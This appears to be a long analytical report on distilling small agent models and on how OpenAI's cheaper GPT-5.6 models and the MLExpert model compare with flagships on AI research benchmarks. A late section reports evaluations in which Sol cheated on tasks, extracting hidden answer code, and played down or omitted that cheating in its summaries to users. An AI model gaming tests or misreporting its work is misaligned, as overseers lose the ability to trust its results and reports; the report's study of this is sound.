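Voting works only if errors are spread evenly. Suppose the student always succeeds on 95 of the 100 steps and has a 40 percent chance on each of the other five. Its average per step is still 97 percent, but it completes 1 percent of tasks without voting and 0.06 percent with it, because voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win on the hard steps. *LEAD* (2026) reports that voting on single steps worked for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where errors are uniformly rare, but not for a checkers puzzle with a few very hard steps.

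### Situations the teacher never reached

Distillation adds a difficulty that the arithmetic leaves out, because the student is trained only on its teacher's text. After an agent misreads a document or breaks a file, it has to continue from a situation its training didn't cover, which makes another error more likely. Li and Goyal tested a related weakness in mathematics by inserting distractions, but an agent can get into an unfamiliar situation through its own actions.

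Researchers met this problem in robotics and other kinds of imitation learning long before anyone distilled language-model agents. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that after one mistake the learner may face observations completely unlike the expert's, so errors compound. Let $H$ be the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the student's chance of departing from the teacher in a situation the teacher would reach. If a mistake at step $t$ ruins the remaining $H-t$ steps, the expected number of ruined steps is at most

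$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t) = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.45 steps in a 10-step task and 49.5 in a 100-step task. If the student could recover immediately from every mistake, the totals would be 0.1 and 1.

The 2010 paper proposes a remedy called DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached, and adds those answers to the training data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no method, including DAgger, can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case. But agents that can recover from mistakes, for example by repeating a search or restoring a file, often don't face the worst case.

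Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, studied what distilled agents do after they make a mistake. They fine-tuned eight students of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on trajectories that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced for HotpotQA and MATH. The students often got stuck. In one example, a 1.7-billion-parameter student kept sending nearly the same search query, while GPT-4.1 changed its query after reading the results.

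The researchers gave each turn a stagnation score between 0 and 1, based on how closely its text matched the most similar earlier turn. Students scored higher than the teacher, and the gap widened with smaller students and later turns, with some scores close to 0.9. Two other measures, one based on similarity of meaning and one on the judgment of another model, gave nearly the same pattern. The students repeated themselves even on the questions they had trained on, so unfamiliar questions can't be the main cause. The scores do not show whether a student repeats itself because it misread a result, failed to update its plan or ran out of ideas.

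### Training on the student's own attempts

Three recent methods let the student act during training, so that it also learns from situations its own actions lead to. They differ mainly in how they use the teacher.

In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the student goes through some ordinary distillation and then attempts a task by itself. If its answer is wrong, the teacher finds and replaces only the earliest bad step, and the student continues from there. The teacher can intervene up to five times, but most tasks need only one correction. The student fine-tunes on the corrected trajectories and then does reinforcement learning that starts just before its original error.

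A Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.0 on eight mathematical and factual tests after plain imitation, 46.1 after fine-tuning on corrected trajectories, and 52.3 after the final stage. Its 72-billion-parameter teacher averaged 51.1. On MuSiQue, whose questions require linking more facts than those in the other factual tests, the student still trailed the teacher, 32.2 to 36.8.

The researchers then tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on longer web-research tasks, where it averaged 30.5 and the same teacher averaged 27.3. One of the four benchmarks, WebWalker, appears in their list of training sources, although they describe these tasks as absent from training. Without WebWalker, the student still leads, 26.3 to 23.6. The student comes from a newer model family than the teacher, so the method may not account for all of its lead.

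Lyu and colleagues also derive an error bound that grows only in proportion to $H$. They acknowledge that the bound assumes the student already makes few errors in the situations it reaches by itself, which is what the training is meant to achieve.

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores every token the student writes, has trouble with tools. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SOD*, found that a faulty tool call can put a wrong result into the context and suddenly take the student far from anything the teacher would write. The teacher's own predictions then become erratic, and its scores can mislead the student. Their solution is to give those scores less weight. They measure the gap $d_k$ at step $k$ as the average size, ignoring sign, of the token score $\ln(q/p)$. The weight at each step works out to approximately

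$$w_k = \frac{d_1}{d_k}$$

with an upper limit slightly above 1. If the gap is 0.2 at the first step and 0.8 after a bad tool call, the teacher's scores count for a quarter as much. If the student recovers and the gap shrinks to 0.3, the weight rises to two thirds.

The table gives average scores on GPQA, LiveCodeBench and two AIME contests. The models could run Python code on all of these tests. The teacher has 4 billion parameters.

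| Training | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Imitation of trajectories | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.3 | 25.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 20.0 | 36.3 |
| Weighted on-policy distillation | 24.2 | 43.0 |
| Teacher | 61.6 | 61.6 |

The larger student kept 69.8 percent of the teacher's score with the weighted method, which also includes reinforcement learning, and 58.9 percent with ordinary on-policy distillation. Imitation did the smallest student more harm than good. Ignoring the teacher after the first bad tool call worked worse than treating all steps equally, probably because students sometimes recover and can still learn from the later steps. Replacing the teacher with a 14-billion-parameter model lowered the smallest student's score under ordinary on-policy distillation but raised it under the weighted method.

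Cao and colleagues use the stagnation score as a training signal. For each training question, the student produces its own trajectory, and training makes the teacher's trajectory more likely than the student's by a margin

$$f = c_0\big(\alpha\max(0,\Delta S) + (1-\alpha)\,w\big)$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the student's average stagnation score minus the teacher's, $w$ is 1 if the student's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $c_0$ and $\alpha$ are settings, both usually 0.5. For $\Delta S = 0.24$, the margin is 0.31 for a wrong answer and 0.06 for a right one. The correction is therefore strongest when a student repeats itself and answers incorrectly. The table shows average scores on the two training sources and on three other question sets, which cover harder mathematics and linked facts.

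| Model | In-domain, imitation | In-domain, new method | Out-of-domain, imitation | Out-of-domain, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.2 | 78.0 | 54.1 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.2 | 67.9 | 41.7 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.0 | 52.7 | 30.5 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.8 | 67.2 | 39.1 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4.1 (teacher) | 80.7 | 80.7 | 67.1 | 67.1 |

Across the eight students, the method also cut the tokens used per task by about a fifth. Neither penalizing repeated words nor shortening the teacher's trajectories helped. The 4-billion-parameter student came within 3 points of GPT-4.1 in-domain and 9 points out-of-domain. On the hardest mathematics problems, it scored 46 against GPT-4.1's 60.

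Agent training hardly changed the students' general test scores. Cao and colleagues gave three students MMLU and three tests of science and common sense before and after training. Each student's average rose by 0.3 to 1.1 points, but MMLU scores fell from 72.7 to 71.3 for Qwen3-4B, from 68.3 to 67.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 60.3 to 59.5 for Gemma 3 4B. The researchers give no error bars, and these declines are far smaller than the one R1's Llama student showed on edited sentences. The tests require only short answers, so they can't show whether the training made the students worse at other long tasks.

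All the evidence for better recovery comes from fairly short tasks. Lyu and colleagues stopped agents after eight steps, and Cao and colleagues after ten. A method that works at that length might not work over a hundred steps.

### Where the gap opens on AgentFloor

In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) looked for the point where small agents stop matching a frontier model. They gave 30 tasks to GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks form six tiers of increasing difficulty, have limits of 1 to 10 steps, and use simulated tools that always behave the same way. The table shows the percentage of runs passed by GPT-5, the best open model overall (Gemma 4 26B), and four Qwen3 models.

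| Tier | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0: follow instructions, no tools | 80 | 100 | 76 | 88 | 80 | 76 |
| A: call one tool | 98 | 96 | 96 | 92 | 76 | 69 |
| B: chain two tools | 82 | 72 | 72 | 84 | 64 | 40 |
| C: choose a path based on a result | 51 | 59 | 36 | 16 | 24 | 9 |
| D: combine conflicting sources | 42 | 32 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
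| E: plan under lasting constraints | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For most small models, the gap with GPT-5 opens at tier C, where they have to choose a path based on what a tool returns. Thirteen of the 16 models scored 36 percent or less there, against GPT-5's 51. Karmakar and Chatterjee conclude that the gap opens at tier E, where GPT-5's lead over Gemma is statistically clear, but that is true only of Gemma, the best open model. Even the result at tier E is modest, since GPT-5 passed only five of 49 runs, about 10 percent, and Ministral 3 8B, another open model, passed 16 percent.

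Overall, GPT-5 and Gemma both passed about 60 percent of runs. But GPT-5's failures at tier A0 all came from a single task, which software scored by checking for particular words. Without that tier, GPT-5 leads by about 3 percentage points.

The paper does not record which models had been distilled. At least four had, because the Qwen team used Qwen3-32B and a larger model to train the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. AgentFloor includes Qwen3-32B and all four of these students. The 14-billion student did about as well as Qwen3-32B through tier B but scored less than half as much at tier C, where its odds of passing were a third of its teacher's. At tiers D and E, the teacher scored too low for a useful comparison. The Qwen team's report describes general distillation rather than training on agent trajectories, so these students may have had less practice with tools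 than those in the studies above.

GPT-5 mostly fails at tier E by giving up early or by making a plan and not carrying it out. Gemma runs out of steps in 41 percent of runs and calls tools that don't exist in another 36 percent. On one tier E task, Ministral 3 8B did the work correctly but never submitted its answer, and adding an instruction to submit raised its score from none of five runs to all five. The same instruction didn't help Gemma, Qwen3-32B or GPT-5. Asking models to plan first, then act, then submit lowered the scores of all four models given that instruction.

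## OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family on AI research tasks

AgentFloor's tasks take at most ten steps and use simulated tools, so they differ greatly from real AI research. In July 2026 OpenAI published results from more realistic tests, based on the company's own research work. It reported results for the flagship GPT-5.6 model, Sol, and for two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. Developers seldom publish such results for their cheaper models.

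### What OpenAI has disclosed about Terra and Luna

The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5.00 | $30 |
| Terra | $2.50 | $15 |
| Luna | $1.00 | $6 |

Terra costs half as much per token as Sol, and Luna costs a fifth as much. Price is only a rough guide to size, because a developer can change it without changing the model. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol* that Sol's price had fallen to $4 and $20 by November. OpenAI does not give parameter counts for the three models, but it calls Terra and Luna "smaller" in its safety report on the release, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

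The system card describes the training of all three models together. OpenAI lists public web data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers, then explains that reinforcement learning teaches the models to reason before they answer. The description doesn't mention distillation. OpenAI may have distilled Terra and Luna from Sol or another model, or trained them without a teacher.

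### How Sol post-trained Luna

OpenAI disclosed that Sol ran Luna's post-training, the stage after pretraining that shapes a model's skills and behavior. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reports that a researcher gave Sol what OpenAI called a "fairly under-specified prompt" through Codex, the company's coding agent. Sol's task was to find the right training configuration, choose suitable GPUs, start the training script and check that the run was working.

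Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, soon clarified that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol's job was to adapt it to a smaller model and launch the run. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Sol therefore saved a substantial amount of engineering time, but the researchers who designed its post-training had already made the difficult choices.

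Sol acted as Luna's engineer, and nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that Luna trained on Sol's outputs, as it would have in distillation. Liu's correction does establish that Luna went through a version of the same post-training as Sol. The gaps between the two models are therefore evidence about what a smaller model lacks when it shares part of a larger one's training, but they measure the effects of distillation only if Luna also trained on Sol's outputs.

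### The research tests

OpenAI rebuilt its set of AI research tests for this release. Models had nearly reached the maximum score on one of the old tests, and another contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test's conditions. The new set has five tests.

The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which originally took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model looks for misaligned behavior or faulty training environments that OpenAI's researchers had already found, without any hint about what to look for. OpenAI regards debugging as a likely early sign of progress in research ability because it requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure.

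In KernelGen 1P, the model writes kernels for OpenAI's own chips. A kernel is a low-level routine that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular chip. The model gets reference materials, a development environment, and tests of correctness and speed, and it must produce a correct kernel that runs faster than a baseline. Solutions that do the calculation on an ordinary processor or fake the speed measurement do not count.

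NanoGPT is a small program for training a language model. The agent has one H100, a data-center GPU, and tries to reach a target level of accuracy in less time by changing the training code and settings. With $t_b$ for the baseline's training time and $t$ for the agent's, the reward is the share of time saved:

$$\frac{t_b - t}{t_b}$$

A script slower than the baseline scores zero. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent, so it would take 2 minutes 46 seconds if the baseline took ten minutes.

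PostTrainBench tests whether an agent can turn a raw pretrained model into a useful one. The Lite version combines three small open base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with four target benchmarks: AIME 2025, school word problems, short programming problems and tool calling. For each of the 12 combinations, the agent has one H100, internet access, a stock of data sets and five hours, half the time allowed in the full version. It decides what data to train on, which method to use and when to change course. With $S$ for the score of the model it submits, the reward is

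$$\frac{S - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{instruct}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. This is the share of the gap closed, with the developer's own instruction-tuned model in the teacher's place. A language model checks each attempt for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and cheating scores zero.

OpenAI published the original MLE-Bench in 2024 with 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a data set. Agents earn medals according to where they would have placed among the human entrants. MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the most informative of the old ones and replaced the rest with problems from 2025 and 2026, such as an Arc Institute challenge on modeling cells. An agent may submit up to three times and see its score on the hidden test data. OpenAI then ranks the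 agent's solution against strong solutions that OpenAI generated with much more computation, so a score of 60 means the solution beat 60 percent of them. Scores on the revised version can't be compared with scores on the original or on MLE-Bench Lite, the 22-task subset that researchers use for small open models.

### Scores on the research tests

The launch page gives these percentage scores for the three models and for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship.

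| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 68.3 | 67.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| KernelGen 1P | 61.1 | 49.2 | 22.4 | 29.3 |
| NanoGPT | 9.69 | 14.5 | 1.66 | 2.65 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3 | 51.5 | 29.6 | 38.8 |
| Combined index | 57.9 | 56.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 |

The table has no exact scores for MLE-Bench Revised because the launch page has no row for it and the system card presents its results only as charts.

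Sol and Terra are hard to tell apart on three of the four tests. Terra's seemingly large lead on NanoGPT means that, from a ten-minute baseline, its script finishes in about 8 minutes 33 seconds and Sol's in about 9 minutes 2 seconds. Both are very far from the human record. On PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI observed that its models sometimes overfit to the evaluation at higher reasoning effort, which hurts their results. This might explain why the more expensive model did not win.

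Luna trails Sol on every task, by 17.5 points on debugging and by a factor of almost six on NanoGPT. The debugging gap is uncertain. With 41 bugs and a single run per model, its standard error would be about 11 points if the models' errors were independent. The actual error is probably smaller, because the models attempted the same bugs and OpenAI probably averaged several runs, since Terra's 67.8 percent does not correspond to a whole number of bugs. OpenAI's launch table has no error bars.

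OpenAI calls its combined measure the RSI Index, after recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Sol's lead of 16.2 points over GPT-5.5 on it was one of the main claims of the launch. OpenAI does not explain on the launch page how it calculates the index. It can't be a plain average of the five tests, because Luna would then need a score of 105 percent on MLE-Bench Revised.

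Luna's index is 72 percent of Sol's, but its plain average over the four tests with published scores is only 55 percent of Sol's. Luna ties GPT-5.5 on the index and trails it by 4 points on the plain average. One possible explanation is that the index gives weight to a test on which every model does well, since OpenAI acknowledges that MLE-Bench Revised is closer to saturation than the original.

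### Comparison with headline scores

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests complex command-line work, and Agents' Last Exam tests long professional tasks in 55 fields. The launch page also reports results on MRCR, a test of long-context recall in which the model must reproduce the reply to a specified one of eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation. The MRCR scores below are for conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens.

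| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 85.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 52.7 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 46.9 |
| Long-context recall | 91.5 | 89.6 | 41.3 | 81.5 |

The launch page's text lists Sol at 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, while the table lists 52.7, but the difference barely affects the comparison.

The next table compares each cheaper model with Sol by score ratio and odds ratio. An odds ratio above 1 means Sol is ahead. Some of these tests give partial credit, and for those the odds ratio adjusts for where scores fall on the scale but doesn't literally compare chances of success. On NanoGPT, for instance, the "odds" are the time saved divided by the time still needed.

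| Test | Terra, score ratio | Terra, odds ratio | Luna, score ratio | Luna, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| KernelGen 1P | 0.81 | 1.6 | 0.37 | 5.4 |
| NanoGPT | 1.50 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 6.4 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 1.02 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Combined index | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.72 | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.98 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 0.96 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
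| Long-context recall | 0.98 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 15.3 |

Luna kept 95 percent of Sol's score on both agent benchmarks but between 17 and 74 percent on the research tests. A ceiling effect does not explain the difference, because the odds ratios follow the same pattern and the scores on Agents' Last Exam are near the middle of the scale. Someone who judged Luna by the two agent benchmarks would seriously overestimate its ability as a research assistant.

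Terra, by contrast, lost about as little on the research tests as on the headline ones, except on kernels. OpenAI made a model at half Sol's price without losing much research ability that these tests can detect.

Luna's long-context score is its worst result by odds ratio. There is only weak evidence that poor long-context performance explains its research results, although a research agent has to read a lot of code and output. Among the research tests, Luna kept the most performance on debugging, which OpenAI describes as a search through large quantities of information. On GraphWalks, another long-context test, in which the model has to trace connections through a network described in the text, Luna scored 81.3 percent at 256,000 tokens, ahead of Terra at 76.9 and GPT-5.5 at 73.7. The launch table also gives Luna the same 41.3 percent on MRCR for conversations twice as long. A model can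 score the same at two lengths, but the identical figure might also be a copying error.

### Other difficult tests

The launch page also covers hard tests outside AI research, and Luna's losses there are about as large.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 | Odds ratio, Sol to Terra | Odds ratio, Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0 | 68.3 | 58.5 | 72.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
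| GeneBench Pro (long genomics analyses) | 28.7 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser's code engine) | 73.5 | 52.9 | 33.2 | 47.9 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

AI research therefore doesn't look like an especially fragile skill. Luna falls well short of Sol on difficult work in several fields, but not on Terminal-Bench or Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI does not explain these exceptions. The tasks in those two tests may more closely resemble common training material, or OpenAI may have tuned all three models for that kind of work.

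Terra lost more on the mathematics and the attacks than on most of the research tests. Its one clear loss on the research tests was on kernels, where the agent has to understand hardware that almost nobody outside OpenAI has written about. The drop was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to work out for itself. Sol scored 7.78 percent, Terra 0.8 percent and Luna 0.18 percent. Both results fit the idea that cheaper models lose more on unfamiliar problems. However, such low scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on very few successes, and GPT-5.5, a former flagship, scored only 0.43 percent.

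### Cheap models and the previous flagship

Terra beat GPT-5.5 on all four research tests, by 12 to 20 points on debugging, kernels and PostTrainBench Lite. A developer who used GPT-5.5 for research in the spring could get better work from Terra in July for less money. Terra lags Sol by less than one generation. Luna matched GPT-5.5 on debugging and beat it on Agents' Last Exam, but lost to it on kernels, NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite.

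For a company that already has Sol, the useful comparison is between one Sol agent and several Luna agents. This matters to OpenAI, which reports that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

How much retrying helps Luna with debugging depends, as with voting, on how evenly its failures are spread across the bugs. If every attempt at every bug had the same 50.8 percent chance of success, two attempts would fix 76 percent of the bugs, more than the 68.3 percent Sol fixes with one, and for less money at launch prices. Extra attempts add nothing if Luna always fails on the same bugs.

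Extra attempts also help only when the results are cheap to check. A kernel is easy to check because it either passes its tests and runs faster or it doesn't. But each attempt in NanoGPT or PostTrainBench Lite also occupies a GPU, for up to five hours in the latter. Five Luna agents would use five times as many GPU hours on experiments as one Sol agent. On a large training run, where the experiment costs far more than the agent's tokens, a cheap agent that wastes runs would lose more on compute than it saved on tokens. Token prices also understate the cost of a model that needs more tokens to finish a task, as DeepSeek found with Flash.

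### Research skills the tests leave out

In all of these tests, OpenAI chose the problem and could score the result. The tests do not measure much of a researcher's work, such as picking a question worth studying, designing an experiment to answer it, noticing that a surprising result is an error, or deciding to abandon an approach after a month. They also don't involve coordinating with colleagues or running thousands of chips at once. OpenAI acknowledges that NanoGPT's small setup does not show that a model can plan and run pretraining at the largest scale. It also found that Sol and Terra often fell back on a narrow set of strategies on PostTrainBench Lite. They can't yet reliably design complete post-training recipes for different models and goals, an ability that wasn't needed to adapt Sol's existing recipe to Luna.

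Research also depends on agents that report honestly what they did. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that Sol can complete and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended so heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts that, according to OpenAI, METR did not consider it robust. METR nevertheless judged from other evidence that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

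AISI found something similar when it gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores. Sol often played down or left out its cheating in its summaries for the user, although it called the behavior cheating in its private reasoning. Both evaluations covered only Sol, so it isn't clear whether the cheaper models cheat more or less than Sol. A difference could affect the PostTrainBench Lite scores, because cheating gets a zero there and a model that cheated more would score lower even if it were better at the work.

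OpenAI's safety testing measured one relevant skill in all three models, completing a difficult task without overwriting changes that a user has made. Sol did so in 44 percent of cases, Terra in 37 percent and Luna in 32 percent. The odds ratio between Sol and Luna is 1.7, which is a somewhat larger gap than on Terminal-Bench and a smaller one than on any of the four research tests.

### The GPT-6.2 pair

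OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT in August. It says in the August edition of *GPT-5.6* (2026) that it didn't rerun the research tests, because the new Sol performed much like the July version on several other evaluations. The July scores are therefore the only ones for these three models.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 as two models. The flagship is now called Astra, and Sol is the cheaper model. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI recommends Sol for everyday work. Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Sol costs $2 and $10.

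OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again includes tests of AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol does not. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework set that threshold at a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. None of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the threshold, and Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to do so.

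Sol and Astra are much closer on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition. Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). On another evaluation, LifeVal, Sol beat GPT-6 Astra, an earlier flagship, at about a seventh of the cost. Like Luna, Sol is a cheap model that nearly matches the flagship on a headline benchmark but ranks below it on AI research. However, the AI research result shows only that Sol missed a threshold, not by how much.

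## MLExpert: a small model trained for machine-learning engineering

Luna and GPT-6.2 Sol are general-purpose models, and both rank below their flagships on AI research. A developer could instead train a small model specifically for research. The strongest evidence that this can succeed comes from MLExpert, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to build machine-learning models for Kaggle competitions. The share of test competitions in which it earned a medal rose from 37.9 to 72.7 percent. They call this rate comparable to Kimi-K3's, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 times as many.

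### Medals on MLE-Bench Lite

The test is MLE-Bench Lite, the 22-task subset of OpenAI's MLE-Bench. The agent writes and runs training code, checks its solutions on validation data it sets aside, and chooses one to submit for grading on hidden test data. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of tasks on which the submission would have won at least a bronze medal.

Each attempt could take up to 12 hours and 3,000 steps on one H200, a data-center GPU. Du and colleagues ran MLExpert and the other small models three times each, so each of their scores is based on 66 attempts.

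The harness stores every solution the agent tries, along with its code, logs and the earlier solution it came from. The agent decides whether to refine the current solution, return to an old one or start again. It can hand data analysis to a sub-agent with a separate context and can mark a solution as untrustworthy if its validation score looks inflated.

### Imitating stronger agents

MLExpert's training had three stages. In the first, it imitated general coding and tool-use trajectories from StepFun, a Chinese AI developer.

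In the second stage, MLExpert was trained to imitate 636 trajectories from stronger models on machine-learning tasks. GLM-5.2 produced 412 of them on 236 Kaggle-style tasks. The other 224 came from 77 scientific tasks based on papers in Nature-family journals; GLM-5.2 produced 143 of these and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max produced 81. The team excluded any training task that overlapped with its tests.

Long runs often get worse after a good start, and a student that imitated them whole would learn the bad endings too. Du and colleagues therefore gave each submission a score $b$ from 0 to 1 for its standing on the competition's leaderboard. They discarded runs whose best submission scored below 0.4. For the rest, they measured how far the later submissions fell below the best one, on average:

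$$d = \frac{b_{\text{best}} - \bar{b}_{\text{later}}}{b_{\text{best}}}$$

If $d$ was above 0.05, the team cut the run after the first submission that reached its best score. Otherwise, they cut it after the last submission. For example, if a run's submissions scored 0.50, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the last two would average 0.65, so $d$ would be 0.19 and the run would be cut after the second submission. If the last two had scored 0.79 and 0.78, $d$ would be 0.02 and the student would train on all four. In both cases, the team also kept up to ten tool calls after the chosen submission, stopping before any later submission.

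The rule keeps failures that lead to a new best result, so the student still trains on some recoveries. It removes recoveries in which the agent only matches its earlier best result.

### Practicing between experiments

In the third stage, MLExpert learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. A full run can take hours, and its final score reflects hundreds of decisions. Du and colleagues divided each run into windows, each covering everything the agent does between one experiment's result and the next. A window's reward depends on the experiment that ends it.

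| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent's code caused an error | −1.0 |
| No error, but no submission to score | −0.6 |
| Valid submission, no medal | −0.4 + $T$ |
| Bronze or silver | 1.0 + $T$ |
| Gold | 2.0 + $T$ |

The trend term $T$ is 0.2 if the submission beats the previous valid one, −0.2 if it is worse, and 0 if the two are equal or there is no previous valid one. Suppose an agent's first script crashes, its second runs but wins no medal, its third is better but also wins no medal, its fourth wins bronze, and its fifth is slightly worse but still wins bronze. The rewards are −1.0, −0.4, −0.2, 1.2 and 0.8.

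Training makes the agent's tokens in a window more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. So it still discourages turning a bad solution into a mediocre one, though less than making no progress. More common methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the best attempt gets a positive signal even if all of them are weak.

The training software can use each window as soon as its experiment ends. It spent 39 percent of its time waiting for data, compared with 88 percent when it had to wait for whole runs. However, an older version of the model may have generated part of a window. The team corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of the newer model's probability for that token to the older model's. It drops tokens whose ratio is below 0.2 or above 4.

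### What imitation and practice each added

The table shows the medal rate after each stage, measured with the team's own harness. The odds ratio compares each stage with the one before it.

| Stage | Medals in 66 attempts | Medal rate | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25 | 37.9 | | |
| General agent trajectories | 31 | 47.0 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Teachers' machine-learning trajectories | 41 | 62.1 | 15.2 | 1.9 |
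| Practice | 48 | 72.7 | 10.6 | 1.6 |

Imitation contributed 24.2 of the 34.8 points, or about 70 percent. Practice contributed the other 10.6 points, a gain about 3.5 times its standard error across repeated runs.

The two contributions are not independent, however. A model that had skipped imitation would win fewer medals during practice, so it would get fewer positive rewards to learn from. Du and colleagues did not test practice on such a model.

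The form of reinforcement learning also mattered. Two conventional forms, which reward whole runs, left the imitation-trained model at 56.1 and 60.6 percent, slightly below where it started. Windowed training reached 66.7 percent without the trend term and 65.2 percent without the correction for older versions. The full method won only four or five more medals than these two variants, a difference that could be due to chance. The team compared all five variants on MLE-Bench Lite, so if it used those scores to choose the final method, that method's 72.7 percent is probably slightly too high.

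A 2013 competition on recognizing birds in audio recordings illustrates what practice may have added. The model trained only by imitation improved its solution from 0.60 to 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fully trained model went from 0.58 to 0.964, moving from simple audio features to fine-tuning a large pretrained audio network. In this single example, the fully trained model started slightly lower and finished ahead because it improved more over successive attempts.

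### Comparison with larger models

The table gives percentage scores for MLExpert, its base model and four larger models. The last column gives scores with a general-purpose harness, which is OpenAI's Codex for the two GPT models and Anthropic's Claude Code for the others.

| Model | Any medal | Gold | Above the median human | Any medal, general harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9 | 22.7 | 62.1 | 42.4 |
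| MLExpert | 72.7 | 50.0 | 84.8 | 69.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7 | 63.6 | 95.5 | 72.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7 | 59.1 | 90.9 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3 | 59.1 | 90.9 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 45.5 | 81.8 | 68.2 |

MLExpert still outperforms its base model under Claude Code, so its advantage does not depend on the harness it was trained in. In either harness, it earns medals on at most two fewer tasks than any of the larger models.

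That is too little evidence to show that MLExpert matches the larger models. With only 22 tasks, each task is worth 4.5 points. Each larger model ran only once per harness, and chance alone can easily put two single runs 10 points apart. Running MLExpert several times and testing every model on the same tasks reduces the error, but a model that was truly 10 points worse could still easily tie.

The other columns suggest a real gap. Kimi-K3 won 14 gold medals, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol won 13 each, and MLExpert averaged 11. MLExpert also scored below the median human on more than three tasks per run, while those models did so on one or two. Its results are closest to those of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, six months before the MLExpert paper.

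MLE-Bench Lite also doesn't distinguish well between strong models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are one task apart on it, although Sol was far ahead on OpenAI's research debugging test. Tying with Sol on the benchmark's Kaggle competitions is therefore weak evidence that MLExpert could do that kind of debugging.

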